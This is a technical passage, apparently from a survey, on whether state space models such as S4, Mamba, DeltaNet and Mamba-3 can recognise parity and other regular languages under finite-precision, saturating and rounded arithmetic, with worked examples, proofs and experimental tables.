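$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = 0,$$

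so without clamping the layer forgets every input after two steps. In this case it forgets even faster. The unclamped difference $u - v$ is 2 after every step, so from the second step on the state is $(2x+1,\ 2x-1)$ and depends only on the current symbol. All the memory comes from the clamp.

Nowak and colleagues prove a much more general result with a similar device. Let the format hold the integers from $-c$ to $c$. To compute $\max(0, v)$ for a number $v$ in that range, subtract $c$, clamp, add $c$, and clamp again. With $c = 10$, the number 4 goes to −6 and back to 4. The number −3 goes to −13, which the clamp raises to −10, and adding 10 gives 0. Two additions with saturation therefore act as a ReLU unit. The update looks linear on paper,

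$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t + b_1 + b_2 + b_3 \quad\text{with } b_2 = -c,\ b_3 = c \text{ in every coordinate},$$

but if the computer clamps after adding each of the last two terms, it carries out the update of a ReLU recurrent network. Such a network can simulate any finite automaton using small integers, so this layer can too, with a matrix that never changes.

### Does saturation refute the conjecture about "since"?

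Conjecture 1 of Alsmann and colleagues, which concerns remembering whether the last symbol other than $a$ was a $b$, fails if the computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest value. Their conditions explicitly include saturation and allow any fixed matrix, so the clamped recurrence is a second possible counterexample.

The clamped recurrence, as Nowak and colleagues write it, does not quite fit the conjecture, in which a layer adds a single increment $B(x_t)$ to the product $Ah_{t-1}$. The clamped recurrence adds several terms one after another. If we merged them into one increment, $-c$ and $c$ would cancel and the effect would disappear.

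We can avoid the cancellation by moving the two terms into the matrix product. We give the layer two extra coordinates that always hold $c$. Each row of the matrix sums the terms from the automaton, then subtracts the first extra coordinate and adds the second. The increment is now added last, so it does not pass through the ReLU step. The layer therefore stores the current symbol and processes it one step later, and the readout, which receives both the state and the current symbol, carries out the final transition. If the computer adds the terms from left to right and caps every partial sum, the layer meets all the conditions. In this arithmetic a single time-invariant layer can recognise every regular language, including parity and the language in the conjecture, although neither paper draws this conclusion.

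The two-coordinate example above doesn't meet the conditions either, because its increment of −3 lies outside the range from −1 to 1. A variant that does meet them uses the integers from −2 to 2, caps the result of every operation, and starts at (0, 0):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B(x) = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates start equal and have the same update, so they stay equal. Call their common value $h$. The computer doubles $h$, caps the result at 2, subtracts $h$ and adds $x$:

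| $h$ | $2h$ after capping | After subtracting $h$ | New $h$ if $x = 0$ | New $h$ if $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value $h$ is 1 after an odd number of ones, and 0 or 2 after an even number. A ReLU readout can compute $|h - 1|$, which is 1 for even and 0 for odd.

In exact arithmetic, $2h - h + x$ equals $h + x$, so this layer is an ordinary counter. Its matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and a change of coordinates turns it into a diagonal layer with those two gates. The two layers are equivalent over the real numbers but not in the capped arithmetic, where the diagonal layer cannot even recognise $(11)^*$ because its gates are non-negative. Assuming that the matrix is diagonal loses little generality in exact arithmetic, but here it determines whether parity is possible.

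The example also answers a question that Alsmann and colleagues leave open, which is whether their fixed-precision models can recognise any language outside AC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates, and parity is known to lie outside it. All the languages for which Alsmann and colleagues construct fixed-precision models are in AC⁰. They think it more plausible that these models never leave the class, since they had found no mechanism for counting modulo a constant. The example provides such a mechanism by combining saturation with a non-diagonal matrix.

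### The order of operations

All these results assume that the computer finishes each step and stores the state before beginning the next. Many implementations instead use a convolution or a parallel scan. A parallel scan treats each step as a pair $(A, b)$ that stands for the map $h \mapsto Ah + b$. It merges neighbouring pairs, with $(A_1, b_1)$ followed by $(A_2, b_2)$ becoming $(A_2A_1,\ A_2b_1 + b_2)$, and then merges the results in the same way. Over the real numbers, both methods give the same results as the step-by-step recurrence.

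Rounded addition is not associative, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ is 0, while $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ is 1. A bfloat16 counter that adds 512 ones one at a time stops at 256. If a scan adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, every partial sum is a power of 2 and the result is exactly 512. Adding in pairs improves the count but doesn't recover parity, because every bfloat16 number above 256 is an even integer.

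A model with the weights of the first clamped example would track parity when run step by step but fail when run in parallel. When a scan merges two steps, it computes $A^2 = 0$, so the merged pair carries nothing over from earlier symbols. The strings 1000 and 0000 then end in the same state, although they have opposite parity. In the wrap-around layer, all orders of evaluation agree because addition and multiplication modulo 16 obey the usual algebraic laws.

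Nowak and colleagues therefore require what they call recurrence-consistent evaluation, in which the order of operations within each step is fixed and each step is completed before the next begins. They note that compilers and hardware may reorder operations for speed, sometimes differently from one run to the next. The same string can then produce different states on different runs, so it is no longer clear which language the model recognises.

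The finite-automaton bound also depends on these conditions. Merrill and colleagues define the sum of many floating-point numbers as the exact sum, rounded once at the end. Under this definition, a convolution with gate 1 can add 1 for each $a$ and subtract 1 for each $b$. The rounded result is 0 exactly when the string has as many $a$s as $b$s, for strings of any length and even in a format with very few bits. The language of such strings is not regular. The finite-automaton argument does not apply because the exact sum, before rounding, can grow beyond what the format can store.

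Theorem 4.2 of Merrill and colleagues places time-invariant models with log precision in TC⁰, but it is about the convolutional form. The clamped recurrence can compose a long list of permutations of five objects, because a finite automaton with 120 states solves that problem. Under a standard conjecture, the problem is not in TC⁰. This does not contradict the theorem, because clamping inside the loop can lead the recurrence to very different states from the convolution.

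Nowak and colleagues write in their main text that the theorem assumes an order of evaluation that is not recurrence-consistent, but in an appendix they write that the order is recurrence-consistent. The main text is right, because under the theorem's definitions a sum or product over many positions is rounded only once, at the end. Either way, the theorem does not bear on parity, because parity is in TC⁰.

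### The arithmetic of deployed models

Neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic. Implementations often store weights and intermediate results in a 16-bit format but compute long sums in 32 bits, so a counter's limit depends on the format of the hidden state, which may differ from that of the weights. With real diagonal gates and step-by-step evaluation, a time-invariant model cannot recognise parity at every length in either format. For most complex gates, it is not known whether a model can do so when the computer rounds at every operation.

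Some systems convert a trained network to integers to make it faster and smaller. According to Nowak and colleagues, they typically add up matrix products in a wider register, then rescale or saturate the result when storing it in the short format. This is closer to the clamped recurrence than to the odometer. Wrap-around is the default for integer instructions on standard hardware, but designers rarely want it for a network's stored state, which would then jump from its largest value to its smallest after a small change in the input.

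An integer model with saturation and a non-diagonal transition could track parity if it ran step by step and clamped in the right places. Nowak and colleagues stress that their results concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them. Training usually runs in floating point and in parallel, where the clamp is absent or acts at different points, so it would be unlikely to produce weights that depend on the clamp.

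## Mamba-style layers with non-negative gates, and mixtures with time-invariant layers

A selective layer would solve parity with a single coordinate if its gate were −1 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 0. Mamba is selective but still fails at parity because its gate is the exponential of a real number, which is never negative.

### How Mamba computes its gate

Gu and Dao treat the input as a signal in continuous time. A coordinate $h$ of the state follows the differential equation $h' = ah + bx$, and each input $x_t$ stays constant for a length of time $\Delta_t$, the step size. Solving the equation over that time gives

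$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta_t a}-1}{a}\,b\,x_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t}).$$

The gate is $e^{\Delta_t a}$. The learned weight $a$ does not depend on the input, while $z_t$ is a learned linear function of the input, so the gate depends on the input only through the step size $\Delta_t$. S4 starts from the same equation but uses one step size for all symbols, which makes it time-invariant.

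The step size is positive for every $z_t$ and $a$ is negative, so the gate lies between 0 and 1. In the default version, the coordinates of each channel start training with $a = -1, -2, -3$ and so on. With $a = -1$, a step size of 0.01 gives a gate of 0.99, and a step size of 5 gives about 0.007.

If we also set $b = 1$, the update becomes a weighted average of the old state and the new input:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

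The larger the step size, the more of its state the layer replaces with the input. Older gated recurrent networks use the same formula.

Other selective models also have non-negative gates. Sarrof and colleagues surveyed several, including Griffin, Gated Linear Attention and HGRN, and found that all compute the gate with an exponential or a sigmoid. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a factor between 0 and 1, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes.

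The exponential is positive only because $a$ is real. Gu and Dao also describe a complex version, in which $a$ is initialized to $-\tfrac12 + ni$ for coordinate $n$ and the gate rotates the state by the angle $n\Delta_t$. They made real numbers the default because they worked well on all but one of their tasks, and they suspect complex numbers help with audio and video but not with text. The negative results below do not cover the complex version.

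### Why a string of ones is enough

No stack of layers with non-negative gates recognises parity at every input length with finite precision (Sarrof and colleagues, Theorem 2). The gates may depend on the input in any way and exceed 1. The readouts and the arithmetic are the same as in Theorem 13.

The proof uses a string of ones, so the bottom layer receives the same vector at every step. Its gate is a function of that vector and is therefore constant, which makes the layer behave like a time-invariant one with a non-negative gate. Since there is no rotation to cancel, the earlier block recurrence applies with a block of length one. Each coordinate of the state therefore stays fixed or moves in one direction, either towards a limit or without bound.

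Mixing, normalisation and rounding turn such a state into an output that eventually stops changing. The second layer then receives a constant input, so its gate is also constant and the same argument applies to it, and then to each layer above. The gates of the upper layers can vary only until the layers below them settle. For large enough $N$, the top layer's output is therefore the same for $N$ and $N+1$ ones.

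For example, suppose the averaging layer starts from state 0 and has $g_t = 1/4$ when the input is a 1. After $t$ ones, its state is $1 - (3/4)^t$, which rounds to 1 at 8 fractional bits for all $t \ge 22$.

Since the proof uses only strings of ones, it also shows that these models cannot recognise $(11)^*$, although a single time-invariant coordinate with the gate −1 can.

Alsmann and colleagues prove the same result about $(11)^*$ for numbers with a fixed total of $b$ bits, without requiring a normalised readout. Their order argument, given earlier, is that on a constant input each coordinate can move through the available values in only one direction, up or down.

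The argument also gives a bound. A coordinate can take at most $2^b$ values, so it stops changing within $2^b - 1$ steps. All coordinates in a layer settle in parallel, and each layer starts to settle no later than when the layer below has finished. The answer of a stack of $L$ layers therefore stops changing after at most $L(2^b-1)$ ones, regardless of width. For two layers and 16-bit numbers, that is 131,070 ones. The bound does not hold for integers that wrap around, where Nowak and colleagues showed that even a gate of 1 allows parity.

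### Keeping and overwriting

A selective layer with non-negative gates cannot alternate on a constant input, but it can choose whether to keep or replace its state based on the current symbol, which is difficult with a fixed gate. A gate of 1 with no increment keeps the state exactly, and a gate of 0 replaces it with the increment. The layer from the section on time-invariant models that stores whether the last symbol other than $a$ was a $b$ or a $c$ works this way.

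Sarrof and colleagues illustrate this memory with the Flip Flop language. Its strings alternate between instructions and bits. The instruction w means "write the next bit", i means "ignore the next bit", and r means "read", so the next bit must equal the last bit written. The string w1 i0 r1 is allowed, but w1 i0 r0 is not.

Two layers are enough. The first one stores the latest instruction, with the gate 0 at instructions and 1 at bits, so that at each bit the second layer can see which instruction came before it. The second layer overwrites its state with the bit if that instruction was w, and otherwise keeps the state:

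| Symbol | w | 1 | i | 0 | r | 1 | w | 0 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate of the second layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Increment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The state is 1 at the first r and 0 at the second, so the bits right after them have to be 1 and 0. The state is always 0 or 1, so there are no rounding errors, and the distance between a write and the next read doesn't matter.

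Sarrof and colleagues also trained a small Mamba model on this language. After about 1,400 training steps it made no errors, even on test strings with longer gaps between writes and reads than in training. The model had only one layer, and they suspect that Mamba's local convolution, which combines each input with a few earlier ones, served as the first layer.

The construction assumes gates of exactly 0 and 1. Mamba's gate, $e^{\Delta_t a}$, lies strictly between these values when $a$ is negative, so it reaches them only through rounding. A gate close to 0 causes little error, since it leaves only a small trace of the old state. A gate close to 1 is more of a problem because the state shrinks at every step, and a gate of 0.999 leaves about 37% of it after 1,000 steps.

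In 32-bit floating point, the gate rounds to exactly 1 if $\Delta_t|a|$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which for $a = -1$ requires $z_t$ to be below about −17. Rounding the state after every step can also keep it from decaying. If the computer stores the state to the nearest 1/256, a gate of 0.999 takes a state of 1 to 0.999, which rounds back to 1. The theorems about what non-negative gates can do allow any non-negative gate function, so this problem does not affect them.

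### From flip-flops to star-free languages

The second layer in the Flip Flop example simulates a set-reset automaton, in which each input symbol either leaves the state unchanged or sets it to a state that depends only on the symbol. In parity, a 1 swaps the two states, so the parity automaton is not a set-reset automaton.

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, as Shakerinava and colleagues summarise it, states that every finite automaton can be decomposed into a cascade of set-reset automata and simple groups, where the groups do the modular counting. In a cascade, the first automaton reads the input, and the second reads each symbol together with the state the first was in just before that symbol. Together with a theorem of Schützenberger, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem implies that cascades of set-reset automata alone can recognise every star-free language.

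Two automata together recognize $(01)^*$. The first stores the previous symbol, or "start" if there was none. The second stores whether an error has occurred. It switches to "error" when it reads a 1 at the start, a 0 after a 0, or a 1 after a 1, and otherwise keeps its state. The pair accepts a string if it is empty, or if there has been no error and the last symbol is a 1. On 0110, the third symbol is a 1 after a 1, so the second automaton switches to "error" and stays there.

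Sarrof and colleagues turn such a cascade into a stack of layers. A set-reset automaton needs one layer, which stores the state in binary. An extra coordinate that is always 1 keeps the normalisation from dividing by zero. To connect two automata, they insert a layer with gate 1/4 that retrieves the first automaton's previous state. If the two automata need $L_1$ and $L_2$ layers, the cascade needs $L_1 + L_2 + 1$, so $(01)^*$ takes three layers with this method.

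Alsmann and colleagues arrive at the same languages through temporal logic, which describes exactly the star-free languages once it includes "since". To evaluate "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", their layer uses the recurrence

$$s_t = \varphi_t\,s_{t-1} + \psi_t,$$

where $\varphi_t$ and $\psi_t$ are 1 if the formula is true at position $t$ and 0 otherwise. The gate is the truth value of $\varphi$. The state is positive as long as $\varphi$ has stayed true after some position where $\psi$ was true, and it drops to 0 when both are false. The number of layers equals the nesting depth of the formula, so it is often possible to read off a sufficient depth directly.

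Some star-free languages need far fewer layers than a general construction would use. For example, Sarrof and colleagues use two layers for the language of correctly nested brackets of $K$ types with at most $h$ open at once. The first layer counts the open brackets, and the second stores the last bracket seen at each depth, using $h$ set-reset memories, one per depth. This takes a width proportional to $h \log K$, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

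Models with non-negative gates cannot recognize any regular language that is not star-free. For every such language, there are strings $u$, $v$ and $w$ such that whether $uv^nw$ belongs to the language depends on $n$ modulo some number $k \ge 2$, however large $n$ is. Sarrof and colleagues state this with $k = 2$, which is too narrow. If the language requires the number of 1s to be divisible by 3, for example, membership can depend on $n$ only modulo 3. Their proof still works for any $k$.

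In the language $(abab)^*$, $v = ab$ and $n$ must be even. If the gate is, say, 1/4 at each $a$ and 2 at each $b$, every repetition of $ab$ multiplies the state by 1/2. A product of non-negative gates is non-negative, so the states at the end of each repetition behave as they do on a string of ones. The final part $w$ applies one more fixed linear map, which can be treated as part of the readout. The model's answer therefore stops changing once $n$ is large.

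Sarrof and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that, at finite precision, stacks with non-negative gates recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. An algorithm can decide whether a given automaton defines a star-free language, so for any problem with finitely many states we can find out in advance whether suitable weights exist.

### Stacking the two kinds of layer

Selective layers with non-negative gates fail on a string of ones, which a time-invariant layer with the gate −1 handles correctly. The proof of Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply to a stack that contains both kinds of layer. In such a stack, the time-invariant layer might produce an alternating signal while the selective layers account for the zeros.

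The alternating signal changes at every position, including zeros. A selective layer can store the signal's value at the last 1, but in 101010… all the ones are at odd positions, where the signal always has the same value, so the stored value does not track parity.

Khavari and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.4 that no finite-precision stack of S4D and Mamba layers can solve parity, even with skip connections and learned initial states. The proof again uses the block $10^{W-1}$ repeated $T$ times as input, with $W$ chosen so that $A^W$ is non-negative for every gate $A$ in the time-invariant layers.

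The induction over layers is the same as for time-invariant stacks, with one new case. Suppose that the input to a Mamba layer has begun to repeat with period $W$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_W$ be the repeating vectors. Over one block, the layer multiplies each coordinate of its state by

$$\tilde A = A(x_1)\,A(x_2)\cdots A(x_W) \ge 0$$

and adds a constant. Seen only at the block ends, the Mamba layer follows the same recurrence as a time-invariant layer, with a non-negative multiplier. Both kinds of layer settle on this input, and each passes a sequence of period $W$ to the layer above.

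For example, let the lower layer have the gate −1, the initial state 1 and no increment, so that its state is −1 at odd positions and 1 at even ones. Here $W = 2$, and the input is 101010…. The upper layer receives both the input bit and the lower layer's state. It uses the gate 1/2 and the increment 1 for the pair (1, −1), and the gate 3/4 and no increment for the pair (0, 1). Each block multiplies the upper layer's state by 3/8 and adds 3/4. Starting from 0, the states at the block ends are 0.75, 1.031, 1.137, 1.176, …, and they approach 1.2 for both even and odd $T$. Other gates and increments would change the limit but could not make the state alternate.

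The theorem has the same gap for irrational angles as Theorem 13, and it covers only diagonal layers. Khavari and colleagues hypothesize more generally that computing parity requires some layer to combine input dependence with negative or complex eigenvalues. This hypothesis is false in capped arithmetic, because the non-diagonal time-invariant layer from the previous section computes parity without input dependence.

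They also leave out normalisation and assume finitely many stored values, but neither is essential. The states at the block ends satisfy the same recurrence as before, so Sarrof and colleagues' analysis of normalised readouts also applies to mixed stacks, even if the integer part is unbounded.

If the time-invariant gates are real, the result also holds when every operation is rounded. For inputs with period 2, the earlier order argument based on the work of Nowak and colleagues applies to both time-invariant layers and layers with non-negative gates. The mixed stack therefore settles when given the input 101010…, whatever its readouts compute.

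Under the theorem's conditions, a model can solve parity only if a single gate both depends on the input and takes negative or complex values. A layer with the fixed gate −1 in one coordinate and a selective, non-negative gate in another doesn't meet this requirement, because the proof treats each coordinate of a diagonal layer separately.

### What trained models do

Khavari and colleagues also tested Mamba and a combination of Mamba and S4D in the experiment where S4D learned parity on 8-bit strings but failed on longer ones. The SSMs had an embedding size of 8 and a state size of 16. The recurrent network was smaller, with one layer and 8 hidden units.

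| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| S4D, two layers | 99.7% | 50% |
| Mamba, two layers | 100% | 50% |
| Mamba and S4D combined | 100% | 50% |

The recurrent network's success shows that 8-bit strings contain enough information to learn the general rule. The failures are weaker evidence, because a model that had only memorised the training strings would also score about 50% on longer ones.

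Shakerinava and colleagues gave Mamba a better chance by training it on strings of gradually increasing length, up to 60. They tried three state sizes, three learning rates and three learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds for each combination. Neither a one-layer nor a two-layer Mamba stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100, while a recurrent network did so at length 1,000. They did not test Mamba combined with S4D, so of the two experiments, only the 8-bit one is relevant to mixed stacks.

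### Mixed stacks and AC⁰

A model that combines the two kinds of layer can recognize some languages that a model with only non-negative gates cannot. One example is the set of strings over $\{a, b, c\}$ in which the last symbol other than $a$ is a $b$ at an even position, which includes $abaa$ but not $baaa$. A time-invariant layer tracks whether the position is even. A selective layer above it adds 1 to its state when it reads a $b$ at an even position, and its gate is 1 at an $a$ and 0 at a $b$ or $c$.

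Alsmann and colleagues prove in Corollary 8 that mixed stacks with fixed precision recognise every regular language in AC⁰, the constant-depth circuit class that excludes parity. The proof uses the known result that temporal logic with "since" and modular predicates describes exactly these languages. The layers also show why this works. The time-invariant layer labels every symbol with its position modulo $m$. For a suitable $m$, the labelled strings of a regular language in AC⁰ form a star-free language, which the selective layers can recognise.

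Corollary 8 is only a lower bound, so it does not prove that mixed stacks stay inside the class. With non-diagonal layers and capped arithmetic, they can fall outside it, as the capped parity layer showed.

For diagonal layers, the block argument gives a matching upper bound, although neither paper states it. Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien showed in 1992 how to tell from its automaton whether a regular language is outside AC⁰. Every such language has two strings $u$ and $v$ of the same length that act like the 0 and the 1 in parity. In a run of copies of $u$ and $v$, the copies of $u$ have no effect, and only the number of copies of $v$ modulo some $k \ge 2$ matters. With suitable text before and after the run, that number decides whether the whole string belongs to the language.

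We can then feed the stack the block $vu^{W-1}$ repeatedly. Because $u$ and $v$ have the same length, the block's length is a multiple of $W$, so the product of the time-invariant gates over it is again non-negative. The product of the selective gates is non-negative over any block. The stack therefore settles and no longer keeps track of the number of copies of $v$. It follows that mixed diagonal stacks recognise a regular language if and only if it is in AC⁰, under the conditions of Theorem 13 without the requirement that every layer be time-invariant.

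## Input-dependent transitions that can change sign

A layer whose state is a single number can track parity at every length if its gate changes sign with the input:

$$h_0 = 1, \qquad A(1) = -1, \qquad A(0) = 1, \qquad B(1) = B(0) = 0.$$

Each 1 flips the sign of the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 1011, the state starts at 1 and becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. It ends negative because the string has an odd number of ones. The state is always 1 or −1, so no rounding error arises in any format that can hold these two numbers, and normalisation does not change the sign.

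The construction comes from Sarrof and colleagues. Their main text mistakenly gives $A(0) = 0$, which would erase the state at the first 0. Theorem 21 in their appendix has the correct value, $A(0) = 1$. Grazzi and colleagues, in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, use a variant that starts at 0 and also adds 1 to the state at every 1 in the input. Its state is then the parity, which on 1011 runs 1, 1, 0, 1.

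### The angle has to depend on the input

A fixed gate of −1 would flip the state at every 0 as well as every 1, and a non-negative gate would never flip it. The previous section showed that putting the input dependence in one layer and the negative gate in another also fails to compute parity.

Even a gate that is both input-dependent and complex can fail. Suppose that $A(x) = r(x)e^{i\theta}$, so that the input affects the size of the gate but not its angle. Over the block $10^{W-1}$, this gate multiplies the state by

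$$r(1)\,r(0)^{W-1}\,e^{iW\theta},$$

which is non-negative whenever $W$ steps make a whole number of turns. The argument for mixed stacks then goes through unchanged, so stacks of such layers cannot recognise parity under the same conditions. It is the angle that has to depend on the input or, for a real gate, the sign.

A complex gate extends the same idea to counting modulo any number $k$. In Theorem 21, the gate is $e^{2\pi i/k}$ for a 1 and 1 for a 0, so each 1 rotates the state by $1/k$ of a turn. For $k = 3$ and the string 1101, the state's angle is successively 120, 240, 240 and 0 degrees. The final angle of 0 means that the number of ones is divisible by 3. Sarrof and colleagues combine such counters with layers that store and overwrite symbols to obtain every regular language known to be in TC⁰.

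The counters for $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ use the gates −1 and $i$, which a computer stores exactly. It has to round the gate for $k = 3$, so that count drifts in the same way as the earlier counter for the position modulo 3.

Stacked layers with real gates can count modulo 4. The lower layer tracks parity, and the upper layer flips its sign whenever a 1 makes the count even, which is when a binary counter carries. Each additional layer adds a binary digit, so $L$ layers count modulo $2^L$. But they cannot count modulo 3, because counting modulo any number other than a power of two requires a layer in which some product of transition matrices has a non-real eigenvalue (Grazzi and colleagues, Theorem 2).

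### Widening the eigenvalue range of Mamba and DeltaNet

Sarrof and colleagues knew of no implemented SSM with gates of this kind. Grazzi and colleagues made one by changing a single formula in Mamba. They replaced its gate $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, with $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1. Since $s = e^{-\Delta_t|a|}$ is never zero, the new gate never reaches −1 in exact arithmetic. It rounds to −1 once $\Delta_t|a|$ exceeds about 18 in 32-bit floating point, or about 7 in bfloat16.

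They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a selective model with non-diagonal transitions. DeltaNet computes a unit vector $k$ and a number $\beta$ from each token and uses the transition matrix

$$A = I - \beta\,k k^\top.$$

This matrix multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $k$ unchanged. In the original model $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can erase what it has stored in the direction $k$ before writing something new there. Grazzi and colleagues let $\beta$ go up to 2, where the matrix becomes a reflection. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 2$, the matrix swaps two coordinates. A layer that applies this swap at every 1 and uses $\beta = 0$ at every 0 runs the two-state parity automaton.

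Their Theorem 1 shows that a finite-precision model can solve parity only if at least one layer has a transition matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. The theorem covers non-diagonal matrices, so it rules out the original DeltaNet as well as Mamba. The condition is not sufficient, since a time-invariant layer with the gate −1 meets it and still cannot solve parity.

Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of each model on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Besides parity, they used arithmetic modulo 5, with expressions such as $2 - 3 - 3 \times 2$. The scores are the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

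| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

With this change, both models go from chance to a perfect score on parity. Sign flips are not enough for arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets, because 5 is not a power of two and Mamba's gates are still real and diagonal. DeltaNet's reflections can be combined into rotations, and Grazzi and colleagues prove that two layers of reflections can add modulo any number. The lower layer tracks whether the position is odd or even, and the upper layer applies one of two reflections for each symbol accordingly. DeltaNet's median score on this task was 0.83, so not every run found a good solution. Arithmetic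 with brackets is not a regular language, and none of the theorems cover it.

Allowing transitions to change sign had little effect on language modelling. For models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, average accuracy over six standard benchmarks went from 46.1% to 45.8% for a DeltaNet with 340 million parameters, from 53.1% to 52.4% for one with 1.3 billion, and from 47.3% to 48.2% for a Mamba with 370 million. DeltaNet became better at predicting code and mathematics, where Grazzi and colleagues had expected state tracking to help, but Mamba became worse at both. The change is also harder to implement in Mamba-2 and some related models, because they multiply gates by adding their logarithms, which requires positive gates.

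### Reflections and rotations in later models

DeltaProduct, a 2025 successor to DeltaNet, applies several reflections per token instead of one. Two reflections make a rotation, so one layer can count modulo 3. More reflections allow more complicated rearrangements of the state, but the computation grows in proportion to their number. According to Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, DeltaProduct with two reflections per token could track arbitrary permutations of four objects on sequences much longer than those it was trained on.

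Other designs use complex gates. Gu and Dao's complex version of Mamba already had an input-dependent rotation angle, but the same step size sets both the angle and the decay. At initialization, a half turn shrinks coordinate $n$ by the factor $e^{-\pi/(2n)}$, a loss of about 10% even for $n = 15$. A parity tracker built from such gates would lose its state quickly unless training reduced the decay.

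*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that treats its state as complex numbers, rotates each one by an angle computed from the input token, and multiplies it by a decay factor between 0 and 1. With 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 scored an average of 0.6 percentage points higher on a set of language tasks than Gated DeltaNet, the next best model. Mamba-3 also differs from Mamba-2 in other ways, so this gain is only weak evidence of the value of the rotations alone.

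For state tracking, an experiment in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) isolates the effect of the rotations. The scores are again scaled, here from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect:

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
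| Mamba-3 with an input-dependent rotation | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |

In the third row, the input changes the size of a complex gate but not its angle. The block argument predicts that this model will fail on parity, and the model did no better than Mamba-2.

Unlike Mamba-3, the adaptive unitary SSM (AUSSM), which Karuvally and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no decay factor. Its gates all have size 1, and the input affects only their angles, so the transition can neither shrink nor enlarge the state. As *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) explains, each model's transition matrices have the same eigenvectors for every token. The matrices therefore commute, which means that their order does not affect their product. This does not prevent the models from computing parity, which does not depend on the order of the symbols, but it limits what a single layer can do with permutations.

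### How long an inexact solution lasts

Training rarely produces a gate of exactly −1. With $A(1) = -0.99$, the state after $t$ ones has magnitude $0.99^t$. If the state is kept exactly and rounded to 8 fractional bits only for the readout, it rounds to 0 for both parities after 621 ones, because its magnitude is then below 1/512, half the spacing between representable values. 32-bit floating point can represent much smaller numbers, so the state stays in the normal range for about 8,700 ones.

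As with gates just below 1, rounding at every step can prevent this loss. If the computer rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 1/256, with ties going to the even multiple, the state's magnitude shrinks to 50/256 and stays there, because $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$ rounds back to 50. The state then alternates between 50/256 and −50/256. A gate of −1.01 also works if the format saturates, since the state grows until it alternates between the largest and smallest available values.

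In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) study errors of this kind in general. Their theorem is about affine updates, which have the form $h \mapsto A(x)h + b(x)$. All the SSMs discussed here have this form when computed exactly.

Suppose a model represents each state $g$ of an automaton by a vector $c_g$. Take an input that returns every automaton state to itself, such as 11 for parity. The model's combined update for this input is also affine, say $F(h) = Mh + b$. If the model is exact, then $F(c_g) = c_g$ for every $g$. Subtracting this equation for two states gives

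$$M(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

So $M$ leaves the differences between the representations unchanged, and therefore also any error $\delta$ that is a combination of such differences:

$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta.$$

The sign-flip layer represents even parity as 1 and odd parity as −1. If an error moves the state from 1 to 0.9, two more 1s in the input take it to −0.9 and back to 0.9, so the error of 0.1 never goes away. A gate of −0.99 would shrink the error, but it would shrink the distance between the even and odd states at the same rate.

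A network with a nonlinear function inside its loop can correct such errors. For example, suppose the update is $h \mapsto \tanh(2h)$ for a 0 and $h \mapsto \tanh(-2h)$ for a 1. The states for "even" and "odd" are then about 0.96 and −0.96, and each step reduces a small error to about a sixth of its size. Rounding and saturation, which the theorem does not cover, are also nonlinear functions inside the loop, so they can correct the errors of an inexact gate.

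It also does not limit a model that makes no errors. A gate of −1 with an initial state of 1 works at every length because it introduces no errors. The length at which a trained model fails depends on how quickly its errors accumulate. Chung and colleagues show that if each return to the same automaton state adds a small error in a consistent direction, the total error grows in proportion to the number of returns. If the representations are at 1 and −1 and each return adds an error of 0.01 toward the midpoint, the state reaches the midpoint after about 100 returns.

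### Measured horizons

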